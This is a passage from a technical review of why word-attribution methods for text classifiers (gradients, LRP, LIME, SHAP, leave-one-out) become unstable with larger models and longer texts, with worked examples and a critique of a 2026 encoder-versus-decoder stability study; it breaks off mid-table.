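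For the function *f* = *x*₁² + *x*₂², *H*δ is 2δ. Moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) leaves the output at 25 but turns the gradient by 16°, from (6, 8) to (8, 6), so the other input now ranks first. A step of the same length from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the output at 1 and turns the gradient by 90°, from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The Hessian is the same in both cases, but the gradient is shorter in the second, so a change of the same size turns it further. The ranking therefore depends on how large *H*δ is compared with the gradient.

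With input times gradient, editing one word can change the score of an *unedited* word only through the part of the Hessian that links the two. This part of the curvature measures interaction between the words, and it would be zero in a model that just added up a separate contribution from each word. In "Great movie for a great nap!", the meaning of "great" depends on "nap", so if a model captures this, replacing "nap" with "cast" should change the score of "great". Leave-one-out scores also depend on interactions, so this cause could affect explainers that don't use gradients. If larger encoders make more use of context, their attributions may change more because they correctly reflect the model's behavior.

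Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put a limit on how far the gradient can turn while the output stays constant. The inputs with a given output form a surface, much like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If *n* is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby points *p* and *q* on the surface

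$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)$$

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area and *d* is the distance along the surface. They also showed how much room real networks leave. For each of six explainers, they altered 100 photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, until each photograph's explanation resembled that of a different picture. In one case, the explanation for a dog came to look like the explanation for a cat. The network's output typically changed by only about 0.001.

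Text models can behave similarly. In one of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, a review praises a film's "friday-night excitement and milla power". Replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores to 0.18 but changed the model's confidence very little.

None of this shows that larger models are more sharply curved. The formula from Dombrowski and colleagues gives an upper limit, so a sharply curved model can still have stable gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues relate fragility to the number of inputs, not the number of parameters. In their worst case, an edit nudges every input number in the most damaging direction, and the relative change in the scores grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per token and BERT-base has 768, so the change would be only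 15% larger for BERT-large. Their worked example also has one non-linear unit, so every score changes by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same.

To test this directly, one could make the same edits to the inputs of BERT-base and BERT-large, keep the edits that hardly change the logit, and measure the angle between the gradients before and after each edit. If the angles were similar for the two models, curvature would not explain why BERT-large seems less stable.

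### Noisier gradients in deeper networks

BERT-large has 24 layers and BERT-base has 12. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how depth affects gradients in untrained networks. Their simplest network took one number as input and output another, with 200 units in each hidden layer. They calculated its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, and those at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

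They also derived how the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls as the number of layers, *L*, grows. In a plain network, the correlation is 1/2^*L*. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, gives the gradient a direct path around the layer, and the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^*L*. Also adding batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples, slows the fall further, to about 1/√*L*. The table shows the values these formulas give for the depths of the two BERTs.

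| Network | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| With residual connections | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| With residual connections and batch normalisation | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Normalisation helps because each layer adds its output to a running total. As the total grows, normalisation shrinks it more before the next layer uses it, so the gradient depends less on later layers and more on the direct path.

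Transformers also have residual connections, but they use layer normalisation, which standardises the numbers within each token's vector. If it works like batch normalisation, doubling the depth lowers the correlation by about 29% rather than almost eliminating it. The protection may be weaker in BERT, which normalises *after* each addition and so also shrinks the direct path. This is closer to another case in the paper, where each layer is rescaled by a constant and the correlation still falls as (3/4)^*L*. How much this matters in BERT depends on how much each layer adds to the total.

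The table overstates the problem for small edits. Its figures are calculated as if two inputs shared no more active units than they would by chance, but two versions of a review that differ by one word should share far more. If 98% of the units active for one version were also active for the other, the same calculation would give a correlation of 0.78 for a plain network with 12 layers and 0.62 for one with 24. With residual connections, the correlations would be 0.89 and 0.79. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect training to reduce the noise, so a trained model like BERT may have less of it.

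Evidence from trained language models is mixed. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of noise in the attributions of image transformers but not in those of large language models, possibly because text consists of separate words. However, input times gradient did badly at explaining how Llama 2-7B classified film reviews. It scored 0.12 on a faithfulness test where random scores got −0.01 and their own method got 2.50. They blame noisy gradients, but SmoothGrad, which is supposed to average out such noise, got only 0.25, so noise may not be the main problem.

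Noisy gradients can't directly affect SHAP, which doesn't use gradients. Yet between TinyBERT and DeBERTa-xlarge, the mean average difference (MAD) on reviews grew by a factor of 6.0 for SHAP and only 2.7 for input times gradient. Input times gradient also had a 16% higher MAD on reviews for XLM-R than for BERT-large, although both have 24 layers. Depth may contribute, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. We could rule it out if, among encoders that differ only in depth, the deeper ones' gradients changed no more after an edit than the shallower ones' did.

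### Errors in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is supposed to keep the total relevance the same at every layer, but its standard rules fail to do this in transformers.

One problem is the multiplication inside the attention mechanism. Suppose a unit multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12 and has a relevance of 12. The standard rule treats the 4 as a fixed weight and gives all 12 to the 3, then treats the 3 as fixed and gives all 12 to the 4, so the total doubles to 24. Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the rule to both sides of a matrix product causes the same doubling.

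Such errors could build up with depth. For illustration, if a quarter of the relevance went through one such product in every layer, the total would grow by 25% per layer, making it about 15 times too large after 12 layers and 212 times too large after 24. Mersha and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with LRP's MAD on reviews 40% higher for BERT-large than for BERT-base. They may have used rules that avoid the doubling, or rescaled the scores afterwards.

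Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. *XAI for Transformers* analyses input times gradient as a simple form of LRP and shows that the total relevance before a normalisation step is

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here *x* is the step's input, *y* is its output, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every number in the input doesn't change the output, so the positive and negative scores cancel out. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total is left.

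The errors in attention differ from one head to another, so some heads count for too much and others for too little. This can change the ranking of the words, whereas an error that multiplied every word's score by the same amount would not.

The softmax function inside attention can cause even larger errors. Its output is positive even when all its inputs are zero, so some older rules assign relevance to an input of zero. The next step backward through the network then divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, the scores reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude and looked like random noise. With two better rules, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. Dividing by a number near zero also tends to make the scores unstable, because a tiny change in the divisor can greatly change the result.

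*XAI for Transformers* repairs input times gradient by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants when calculating it. The paper tests this repair by starting with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restoring the words from the highest score to the lowest, and tracking the probability of the correct label. On single-sentence film reviews, the average probability was 0.847 without the repair and 0.908 with it. Repairing only the attention gave 0.855 and repairing only the normalisation gave 0.907, so normalisation was the bigger problem. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations left out the blocks between the attention layers, so two papers that use this repair may not have run the same method.

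Treating the attention weights as constants ignores how words affect where the model attends. Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, accounts for this. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so if 3 × 4 has a relevance of 12, the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. At the softmax, it assigns part of the relevance to a separate bias term. On Llama 2-7B's classifications of film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for faithfulness, compared with 1.72 for the method that treats the weights as constants.

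But AttnLRP isn't clearly better for encoders. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with leave-one-out scores for BERT-base. On single-sentence reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the simpler repair. On full reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. A low correlation doesn't prove that AttnLRP is wrong, because leave-one-out has its own faults, such as giving no credit to redundant words. A more worrying problem is that splitting products equally makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if 2 and 3 are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if 3 and 4 are multiplied first.

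You et al. also found that the softmax rule did the most harm in the middle and later layers. This fits the idea that deeper models suffer more, but they tested only one model size. Neither repair is complete. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers still lose relevance because they ignore positional encoding, which marks each word's place in the text.

These papers mostly test whether the scores are faithful, not whether they are stable under edits. One could test whether the broken rules cause the size trend by computing attributions for BERT-base and BERT-large with both the standard and the repaired rules. If BERT-large were still less stable by the same proportion after the repair, the broken rules would not be the cause. Even if they were, they would explain only the results for LRP and, because of the normalisation problem, input times gradient, not those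 for SHAP, LIME or attention weights.

### Larger logits

A larger model can also look less stable even when it ranks the words in the same order. Suppose model B has the same design as model A, but all its logits are three times as large, so both models always choose the same label. The table shows made-up input-times-gradient scores before and after an edit elsewhere in the text.

| Word | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
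|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| cast | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| dull | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.24 |

The total change divided by the total size of the original scores is 0.12 for both A and B, and the order of the words is the same in both models. B looks three times less stable by mean absolute difference (0.070, against 0.023 for A) only because its scores are larger. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both rescale their scores before comparing them, so this difference in scale can't affect their results.

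Larger encoders might well have larger logits. During fine-tuning, a model that already classifies a training example correctly can reduce its loss further just by scaling up its logits. With two classes, raising the difference between the logits from 3 to 6 lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.049 to 0.002. A large encoder that fits all its training examples can keep lowering its loss this way as long as training continues, so the number of training steps may matter as much as the size of the model.

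From the smallest encoder to the largest, MAD for input times gradient grew by a factor of 2.7 on reviews and 3.1 on tweets. Logits about three times as large would be enough to explain this increase, but they should have the same effect on every explainer whose scores are proportional to the logits. On reviews, MAD grew by a factor of 2.8 for LRP but only 1.5 for Grad-CAM. If all three methods explained the logits without rescaling, larger logits could explain only part of the increases. They can't explain the increase for attention weights, which don't depend on the output.

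The effect can reverse if the explainer uses probabilities. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. Suppose this difference is 1 for model A and 3 for model B, so their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.197 for A and 0.045 for B. B's logit gradient is three times as large as A's, but its probability gradient is only 69% as large. If the edit leaves the output unchanged, B looks about 30% more stable by the same measure, even though both models rank the words identically.

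Differences in scale are the easiest of the five causes to check. If the trend with model size disappeared after dividing each model's scores by their average magnitude, differences in scale would be enough to explain it. If the ranking of words by score also changed more in larger models, there would have to be another cause.

### Very confident predictions

When a model is very confident, removing one word barely changes the probability it predicts. Suppose that removing word A lowers the difference between the two logits by 1, and removing word B lowers it by 0.8. The table shows the leave-one-out scores of both words for an unsure model and a very confident one.

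| Difference between logits | Probability | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00058 | 0.00041 |

The confident model's scores are bunched together near zero, but this doesn't make them easier to reorder, because the probability always rises with the difference between the logits. If A has the higher score on the logit scale, it also has the higher score on the probability scale, however confident the model is. An edit that swaps the two words in one row of the table would also swap them in the other.

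Rounding can break this rule. Many programs use 16-bit numbers to save memory, and in one common format (float16) the numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. A and B would then have the same score in the second row, and their order would depend on how the program breaks ties. Random sampling can also add noise, which may be larger than the gaps between the scores. LIME's variants often lack many words at once, so their probabilities can vary widely even when removing any single word has almost no effect.

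Saturation is more serious when it happens inside the network, before the final softmax. Removing one of ten words of praise from a review may barely change the *logit*, so each word gets a small score. An edit that shifts two words' scores by 0.01 in opposite directions can swap their order if the scores are 0.03 and 0.02, but not if they are 1.0 and 0.8. If larger encoders recognise more of the praise in a review, they may saturate more often and rank the words less reliably.

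Explaining logits instead of probabilities avoids the problem at the final softmax but not inside the network. For explaining probabilities, Achtibat and colleagues suggest first dividing the logits by a constant, which makes the model less confident.

Saturation is a poor explanation for Mersha and colleagues' results, because it makes the scores smaller. Smaller scores usually differ less, so very confident models should have a lower MAD, but the larger encoders had a higher one. Saturation could still affect rank measures and flip rates, which count a swap between two nearly tied words as much as a swap between words with very different scores. One could check this by comparing a small and a large encoder only on texts where they are about equally confident and their logit scores are of similar size. If the large encoder still changed its top word more often, saturation would not be the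 reason.

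## Why might a longer text give less stable attributions?

A 230-word film review can have less stable attributions than an 11-word tweet because it is longer. An explainer that samples at random has to estimate more scores, often from the same number of samples. More words could take the top places in the ranking, and editing a fixed percentage of the text changes more words. Length also affects the stability measures themselves, with some giving worse results for longer lists of words and others giving better ones.

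Most comparisons of short and long texts mix these effects, including Mersha and colleagues' comparison of reviews with tweets. The evidence is strongest for random sampling. For explainers that don't sample, it is less clear that length itself makes attributions less stable.

### More scores from the same number of samples

By default, LIME generates 5,000 variants of a text. That is about 450 variants per score for an 11-word text, but only about 22 for a 230-word review. These figures are somewhat higher if words repeat, because repeated words share a score.

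Burger and colleagues (2023) saw the effect when they changed only the number of samples, from 1,000 to 7,000. Explanations were clearly least stable for film reviews, which averaged 230 words and had an average similarity to the default explanation of 71.5%. But symptom descriptions averaging 29 words scored slightly higher (84%) than texts labelled for gender bias averaging 11 words (82%), so stability did not fall steadily with length. Below about 4,000 samples, small changes in the number of samples had a large effect on the explanations for reviews, while short texts had quite stable explanations even with far fewer samples.

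Much longer documents need many more samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used LIME on cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 words. With 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that LIME needed about 50,000 samples, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. They switched to a gradient method that explained 1,000 reports in 50 minutes, compared with roughly 80 hours for LIME.

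SHAP has the same problem. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained two BERT classifiers on 500 texts each, repeating the process five times with different random seeds. One classifier labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how well the rankings from different runs agreed. "Shared" is the average number of top-five words that two runs had in common, and the times are for one review.

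| Method | Rank correlation, reviews | Shared, reviews | Rank correlation, sentence pairs | Shared, sentence pairs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 123 |
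| Shapley sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 184 |

According to Yang, Yin and colleagues, earlier papers typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. Even with 2,000, two runs on the same review shared only about half of their top five words. Within each dataset, the correlations also fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already clear at 20 tokens. Chance agreement can't explain this trend, because two unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero at any length. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang's (2026) doctoral thesis, restates the result, so it is not independent evidence.

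The last row of the table shows a different way to estimate Shapley values. It runs the model each time it adds a word, so 25 orderings take about 500 runs for a 20-token text and 5,000 for a 200-token text. The extra runs probably help explain the high correlation on reviews. On those reviews, this method was more stable than Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples when measured by correlation over the whole list, but less stable when measured by overlap in the top five words.

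### Why longer texts need more samples

Yang, Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is short phrases that strongly affect the label. Longer texts contain more phrases, and they argue that each one is less likely to appear in a sample. But a given pair of words is more likely to appear in a sample when the text is longer. LIME first picks how many words to delete and then picks the words at random, so both words remain in 27% of the samples of an 11-word text and 33% of the samples of a 230-word text. Under Kernel SHAP's rule, the figures are 33% and 42%. The number of pairs also rises, from 55 to 26,335. Each pair may have an effect of its own that the explainer's linear model can't represent, and these effects act as noise when it estimates the scores of single words.

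Words in longer texts also tend to have smaller scores. In an ordinary regression with many more samples than words, the random error in a word's score depends mainly on the number of samples and on how much of the output the linear model fails to explain, and hardly at all on the number of words. If the typical score shrinks in proportion to length, the scores in a 230-word review are about 21 times smaller than those in an 11-word tweet, so the same error disturbs the ranking far more. The error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so making it as small relative to the scores as it is for the tweet would take about 440 times as many samples. This estimate is too high for the top-ranked words if the review has one or two words with large scores.

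Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved how many samples are enough for LIME's scores to settle. Leaving out constant factors, the number is

$$n\gtrsim\max\left\{M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2},\,Md^5e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of distinct words, and *M* is a bound on the model's output, so *M* is 1 when the output is a probability. The bandwidth ν controls how much LIME downweights variants with many deletions. With this many samples, the chance that the list of scores is at least ε away from its long-run value is at most η.

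Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the *d*⁹ term by 512. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, but far fewer may be enough. At LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25, the factor e^(10/ν²) is about 10⁶⁹, which makes the formula useless for choosing a sample size in practice. The experiments are a better guide, and suggest tens of thousands of samples for texts of a few thousand words.

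Sampling explainers don't always become less stable as inputs get longer. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applies several explainers to models that predict the next steps of business processes from sequences of events. Across datasets, LIME's stability fell as the average sequence got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a model built from decision trees. The paper's own explainer became slightly more stable, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.18. The contrast suggests that LIME's way of sampling is part of the problem, although these sequences are not texts and the datasets differ in more than length.

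### More words compete for the top place

Leave-one-out has no sampling noise, but its top-ranked word can still change more easily in a long text if the leading scores are closer together. Suppose a text has *n* words with independent scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected gap between the two highest scores is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is 0.083 for 11 words, 0.033 for 29 and 0.004 for 230. An edit that moves each score by about 0.01 would rarely change the top word of the tweet but would often change that of the review.

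In real texts, a few words usually matter a lot and most hardly matter, so scores are rarely uniform. An exponential distribution, in which high scores are rarer than low ones, has a similar shape. Under this distribution, the expected gap between the top two scores equals the average score, however many words there are, and the expected gap between ranks *j* and *j* + 1 is the average score divided by *j*. With an average score of 0.05, the top two words are 0.05 apart in both the tweet and the review, but the review's 100th and 101st words are only 0.0005 apart. Extra length would then make the lower ranks easy to reorder without making the top ranks less stable.

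The average score may fall as the text gets longer. If the scores add up to a fixed total, as they do with SHAP for a given prediction, doubling the number of words halves the average score and the gap between scores. The ranking becomes less stable only if the changes caused by an edit don't shrink as well.

Text length alone doesn't determine how stable the top-ranked words are, and results from Zhang and colleagues support this. They used leave-one-out and made the same edits for every model. For the encoder BERT, the overlap between the old and new top five words was 0.71 on single-sentence film reviews and 0.49 on full reviews. For the decoder Llama 70B, it was 0.90 on single sentences and 0.91 on full reviews. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoders spread importance over more tokens in long texts because each token draws on the whole text. They could check this by comparing how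 concentrated their existing scores are in the two kinds of model.

### More edits, and text that the model never reads

Burger and Walter note that most experimenters limit edits to a share of the words. In their word-level tests, Zhang and colleagues changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, rounding the number of edits down. This gives 0, 1 or 2 edits in an 11-word text and 11, 23 or 46 in a 230-word text. At the 5% level, texts of fewer than 20 words don't change at all, as in Marjanović and colleagues' test. Some of BERT's apparent advantage on short texts must come from this rounding.

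Burger and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their search was allowed to change 10% of the words but always at least three, so it could change 27% of an 11-word text and only 10% of a 230-word review. Fixing the number of edits is no fairer, but experimenters could at least test both rules and check whether length affects stability in the same direction under each.

Programs also usually truncate very long texts, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. An edit after the cut-off has no effect on the model, so the attribution looks perfectly stable. But an edit before the cut-off can accidentally push later tokens past the limit. If a typo splits a one-token word into three tokens, for example, the last two tokens that used to fit are dropped.

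Explainers that delete words can also let in text that was cut off from the model's original input. LIME deletes about half of the words on average, so a typical variant of a 700-token review fits within the model's input limit. The model then processes the end of the review, which didn't affect the original prediction. Replacing words with a placeholder, as Yang, Yin and colleagues did, avoids this because the remaining words keep their positions.

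The cut-off can even become a clue to the label. *Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025) describes a classifier of French news articles that gave great importance to the marker at the end of the input. Articles in one class were often too long and stopped abruptly at the marker, so the classifier could use it to recognise them. Loncour avoided this by cutting all articles to 100 tokens and then removing any unfinished sentence. Dhaubhadel and colleagues reversed the order of the words in pathology reports before cutting them, because the end of a report usually contains the more important information.

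### How the measure changes with length

Whether longer texts look less stable can depend on the measure. Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unedited texts and recorded how far the top *k* words moved and what share of them stayed in the top *k*. The table shows their results for BERT. The "shuffled" columns give the values expected if the second list were in random order, treating every word as distinct.

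| Text | Average words | *k* | LIME samples | Rank change | Rank change, shuffled | Top-*k* overlap | Overlap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias texts | 11 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Symptoms | 29 | 3 | 2,500 | 1.65 | 13.1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Reviews | 230 | 5 | 4,500 | 5.66 | 112.5 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

By rank change, the reviews are ten times less stable than the gender-bias texts. By overlap, they are almost equally stable. The main reason is that a word has further to fall in a longer list. The top word of an 11-word text can drop by at most 10 places, while the top word of a 230-word review can drop by 229. As a share of the change expected from shuffling, the rank change is 12% for gender-bias texts, 13% for symptoms and only 5% for reviews, so on this scale the reviews are the *most* stable. (If the published rank change is a total over the top words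 and not an average, the larger *k* for reviews inflates it further, and the reviews look even better on this scale.)

The nearly constant overlap doesn't prove that attributions are as stable for longer texts. Burger and colleagues used three times as many samples for reviews as for gender-bias texts, which must have hidden some of the extra noise. They also used a different *k* for each dataset. The pattern varies between models too. For RoBERTa, the overlap was 0.93 for gender-bias texts, 0.76 for symptoms and 0.82 for reviews.

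Using the same *k* for every text also makes short texts look more stable, because two random rankings of *n* words share, on average, *k*/*n* of their top *k* words. With *k* = 5, this share is 45% for 11 words, 17% for 29 and 2% for 230. An explainer that returned random numbers would therefore look moderately stable on the shortest texts. Two random rankings have no top-five words in common 1% of the time for an 11-word text and 90% of the time for a 230-word text.

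For example, the correlation between runs of Kernel SHAP with 25 samples was close to zero on both datasets, at 0.04 for reviews and 0.06 for sentence pairs. Yet the runs shared more than twice as many of their top five words on sentence pairs as on reviews (0.97 words against 0.43). Chance alone would give an overlap of 0.97 for a text of about 26 tokens. Sentence pairs are usually shorter than restaurant reviews, so chance agreement, rather than better explanations, probably accounts for most of the difference.

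Correlations over the whole list can make long texts look *more* stable. If only two adjacent words in the importance ranking swap places, Kendall's tau is 0.96 for an 11-word text and 0.9999 for a 230-word text. Even if the swap is between the two most important words, it affects only one of the 26,335 word pairs in the longer text. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example from retraining, comparing the attributions of 50 decision-tree models trained on newsgroup posts with a vocabulary of up to 1,000 words. The average rank correlation between models was 0.905, but the top word was unstable for 60% of the posts, and the top three were unstable for 91%.

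Score distances can also make long texts look more stable when the scores have a fixed total, as attention weights do. The scores can differ little between runs even when the ranking changes completely. In the experiment with restaurant reviews, Kernel SHAP's mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00 with 25 samples, although the rankings were almost unrelated. With 200 samples, it rose to 0.82, although the rankings agreed slightly better. A regression's estimates often vary most when it has about as many samples as scores to estimate, which may explain the larger difference with 200 samples. With 25 samples, the regression probably spread the total over all the words, so each score, and any change in it, was small.

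### Length and coherence across retrained models

Loncour ran one of the few experiments that varied length while keeping the task the same. He took sentences from Wikipedia that contained a first name, and made one copy with "John" and another with "James". The classifier only had to detect which name was present. He used one dataset of 10-word texts and another of 50-word texts. For each dataset, he trained RoBERTa 100 times with different random seeds and explained 100 new texts with LRP, which involves no sampling. He calculated how well each model's attribution correlated with the average attribution of the other 99.

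The longer texts had lower correlations. When Loncour paired short and long texts at random, the confidence intervals overlapped for only 12 of the 100 pairs. But the difference was small, with most correlations above about 0.95 for both lengths. For the one 50-word text he examined more closely, all 100 models ranked the name first. They disagreed about the other words, whose scores were close to zero.

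The correlation formula alone may explain this result. Suppose the name always scores 1, and every other word scores 0 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected correlation with the noise-free attribution is then about 0.998 for 10 words and 0.990 for 50, because the longer text has more noisy words but still only one name. A user who looks only at the top word would see no difference. To make the comparison fairer, Loncour recommends keeping only the top *k* scores, with the same *k* for all lengths. With *k* = 1, his 50-word example is perfectly stable.

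Loncour also shuffled the words in each text and retrained the models on the shuffled texts. Shuffling made the attributions for 10-word texts less stable, even though the task was just as easy. It made little difference for 50-word texts, and attributions for shuffled texts of 10 and 50 words were about equally stable. He thinks the attributions of shuffled texts are already so noisy that extra length hardly matters. The effect of length in this experiment depended on whether the text was coherent, so each additional word doesn't reduce stability by a fixed amount.

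These results concern retraining models, not editing inputs, and the task is much simpler than judging a review. In real tasks, several words can each justify the label, and different models may pick different ones. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, compared two such tasks. Attributions varied less between retrained models for scientific abstracts, which averaged 148 tokens, than for French press articles, which averaged 339. The researchers think vocabulary is the more likely cause, because words specific to astrophysics or mathematics make the abstracts easy to tell apart, but they acknowledge that length and language could also have contributed.

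## Do other studies find that larger models are less stable?

Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday ran the main other test of stability across model sizes. They found that larger decoders were more stable, in that edits changed the top-ranked word less often. Three smaller studies compared encoders of different sizes, but they mostly measured how good the attributions were, not how stable. None shows a clear loss of stability in larger models.

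### The test on decoders

In a paper released in April 2026 and revised in July, Zhang and colleagues tested two encoders, BERT-base (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa-base (125 million), and four decoders: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They used 200 single-sentence film reviews (SST-2), 200 news items sorted into four topics (AG News) and 200 full film reviews (IMDB).

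They edited each text in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. They made each kind of edit at three strengths, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words, although the strength of a back-translation can't really be set. They gave the same edited texts to all six models, so 600 texts with 18 edits each made 64,800 cases.

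The decoders classified each text in response to a fixed prompt. The explainer was leave-one-out, applied to the probability of the predicted label. Leave-one-out doesn't sample at random, so the test doesn't need an unedited control.

The table shows the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the top word changed. "Same label" covers only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The last column is the average Jaccard overlap of the top five words.

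| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Average, same label | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
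| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders, 0.149 for the two smallest decoders and 0.083 for Llama 70B. Label changes don't explain the pattern, because the rates hardly change when the researchers exclude those cases. However, the model's confidence may still have changed in the remaining cases.

The encoders were least stable on the longest texts, but the decoders didn't become steadily less stable as texts got longer. All four decoders were most stable on AG News, whose texts are longer than those in SST-2 and shorter than those in IMDB. AG News also has a different task and more labels, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of length.

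The best evidence about size comes from comparing models within a family. Llama 70B had a lower flip rate than Llama 8B on all three datasets, by 45% on average. Qwen 14B's flip rate was 19% lower than Qwen 7B's, and nearly all of that difference came from AG News. On SST-2, the two Qwen models had almost the same flip rate (0.148 and 0.146), and the larger model had slightly lower top-five overlap (0.876 against 0.880).

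The paper's error bars understate the role of chance. For BERT on IMDB, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.574 to 0.607, which is about what one gets by treating all 3,600 cases as independent. But these cases are 18 edited versions of each of 200 texts. If a text's versions tend to flip together, the true interval could be up to four times as wide. Even with intervals that wide, chance would not explain the difference between the two Llamas or between encoders and decoders, but it might explain the difference between the two Qwens.

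Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 SST-2 cases with BERT. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same cases. They conclude that the encoders' instability isn't specific to leave-one-out. That may be right, but some of LIME's flips must be explainer noise, and they tried LIME on only one model. Whether larger decoders also look more stable with LIME, SHAP or a gradient method is unknown.

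### Encoders against decoders

The study's smallest decoder has over 50 times as many parameters as its largest encoder, so the gap between the two groups could come from size, architecture or both. The groups also differ in training data and in how they classify, since the decoders answer a prompt and the encoders use a classification layer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and size are confounded. Their abstract in the conference proceedings states without qualification that decoders give more stable explanations than encoders. Their 16 July revision adds "at the model sizes we evaluate" and limits the claim about size to decoders.

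Another result casts doubt on the encoder figures. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, and BERT did so on SST-2, even though many of the edits were severe. Deleting 20% of the characters at random damages about two-thirds of five-letter words, and deleting 20% of the words sometimes removes the only word of praise in a sentence. A classifier that has learned to judge film reviews should occasionally change its label after such edits, as all four decoders did in 1.5% to 4% of cases.

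Zhang and colleagues call this combination of constant labels and changing explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox", but it may come from untrained classification layers. The paper's description of its set-up doesn't mention fine-tuning the encoders. If their classification layers still had random starting values, the models might give nearly every text the same label, and the leave-one-out scores would be tiny and almost meaningless. The top word would then change easily while the label stayed the same.

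This is only a suspicion, which the encoders' accuracy on the unedited texts would confirm or rule out. If it were correct, the comparison between encoders and decoders and the finding that BERT is less stable on longer texts would both be worthless, but the comparison between Llama 8B and Llama 70B would be unaffected.

### What counted as a flip

The encoders' flip rate depended enormously on the kind of edit:

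| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
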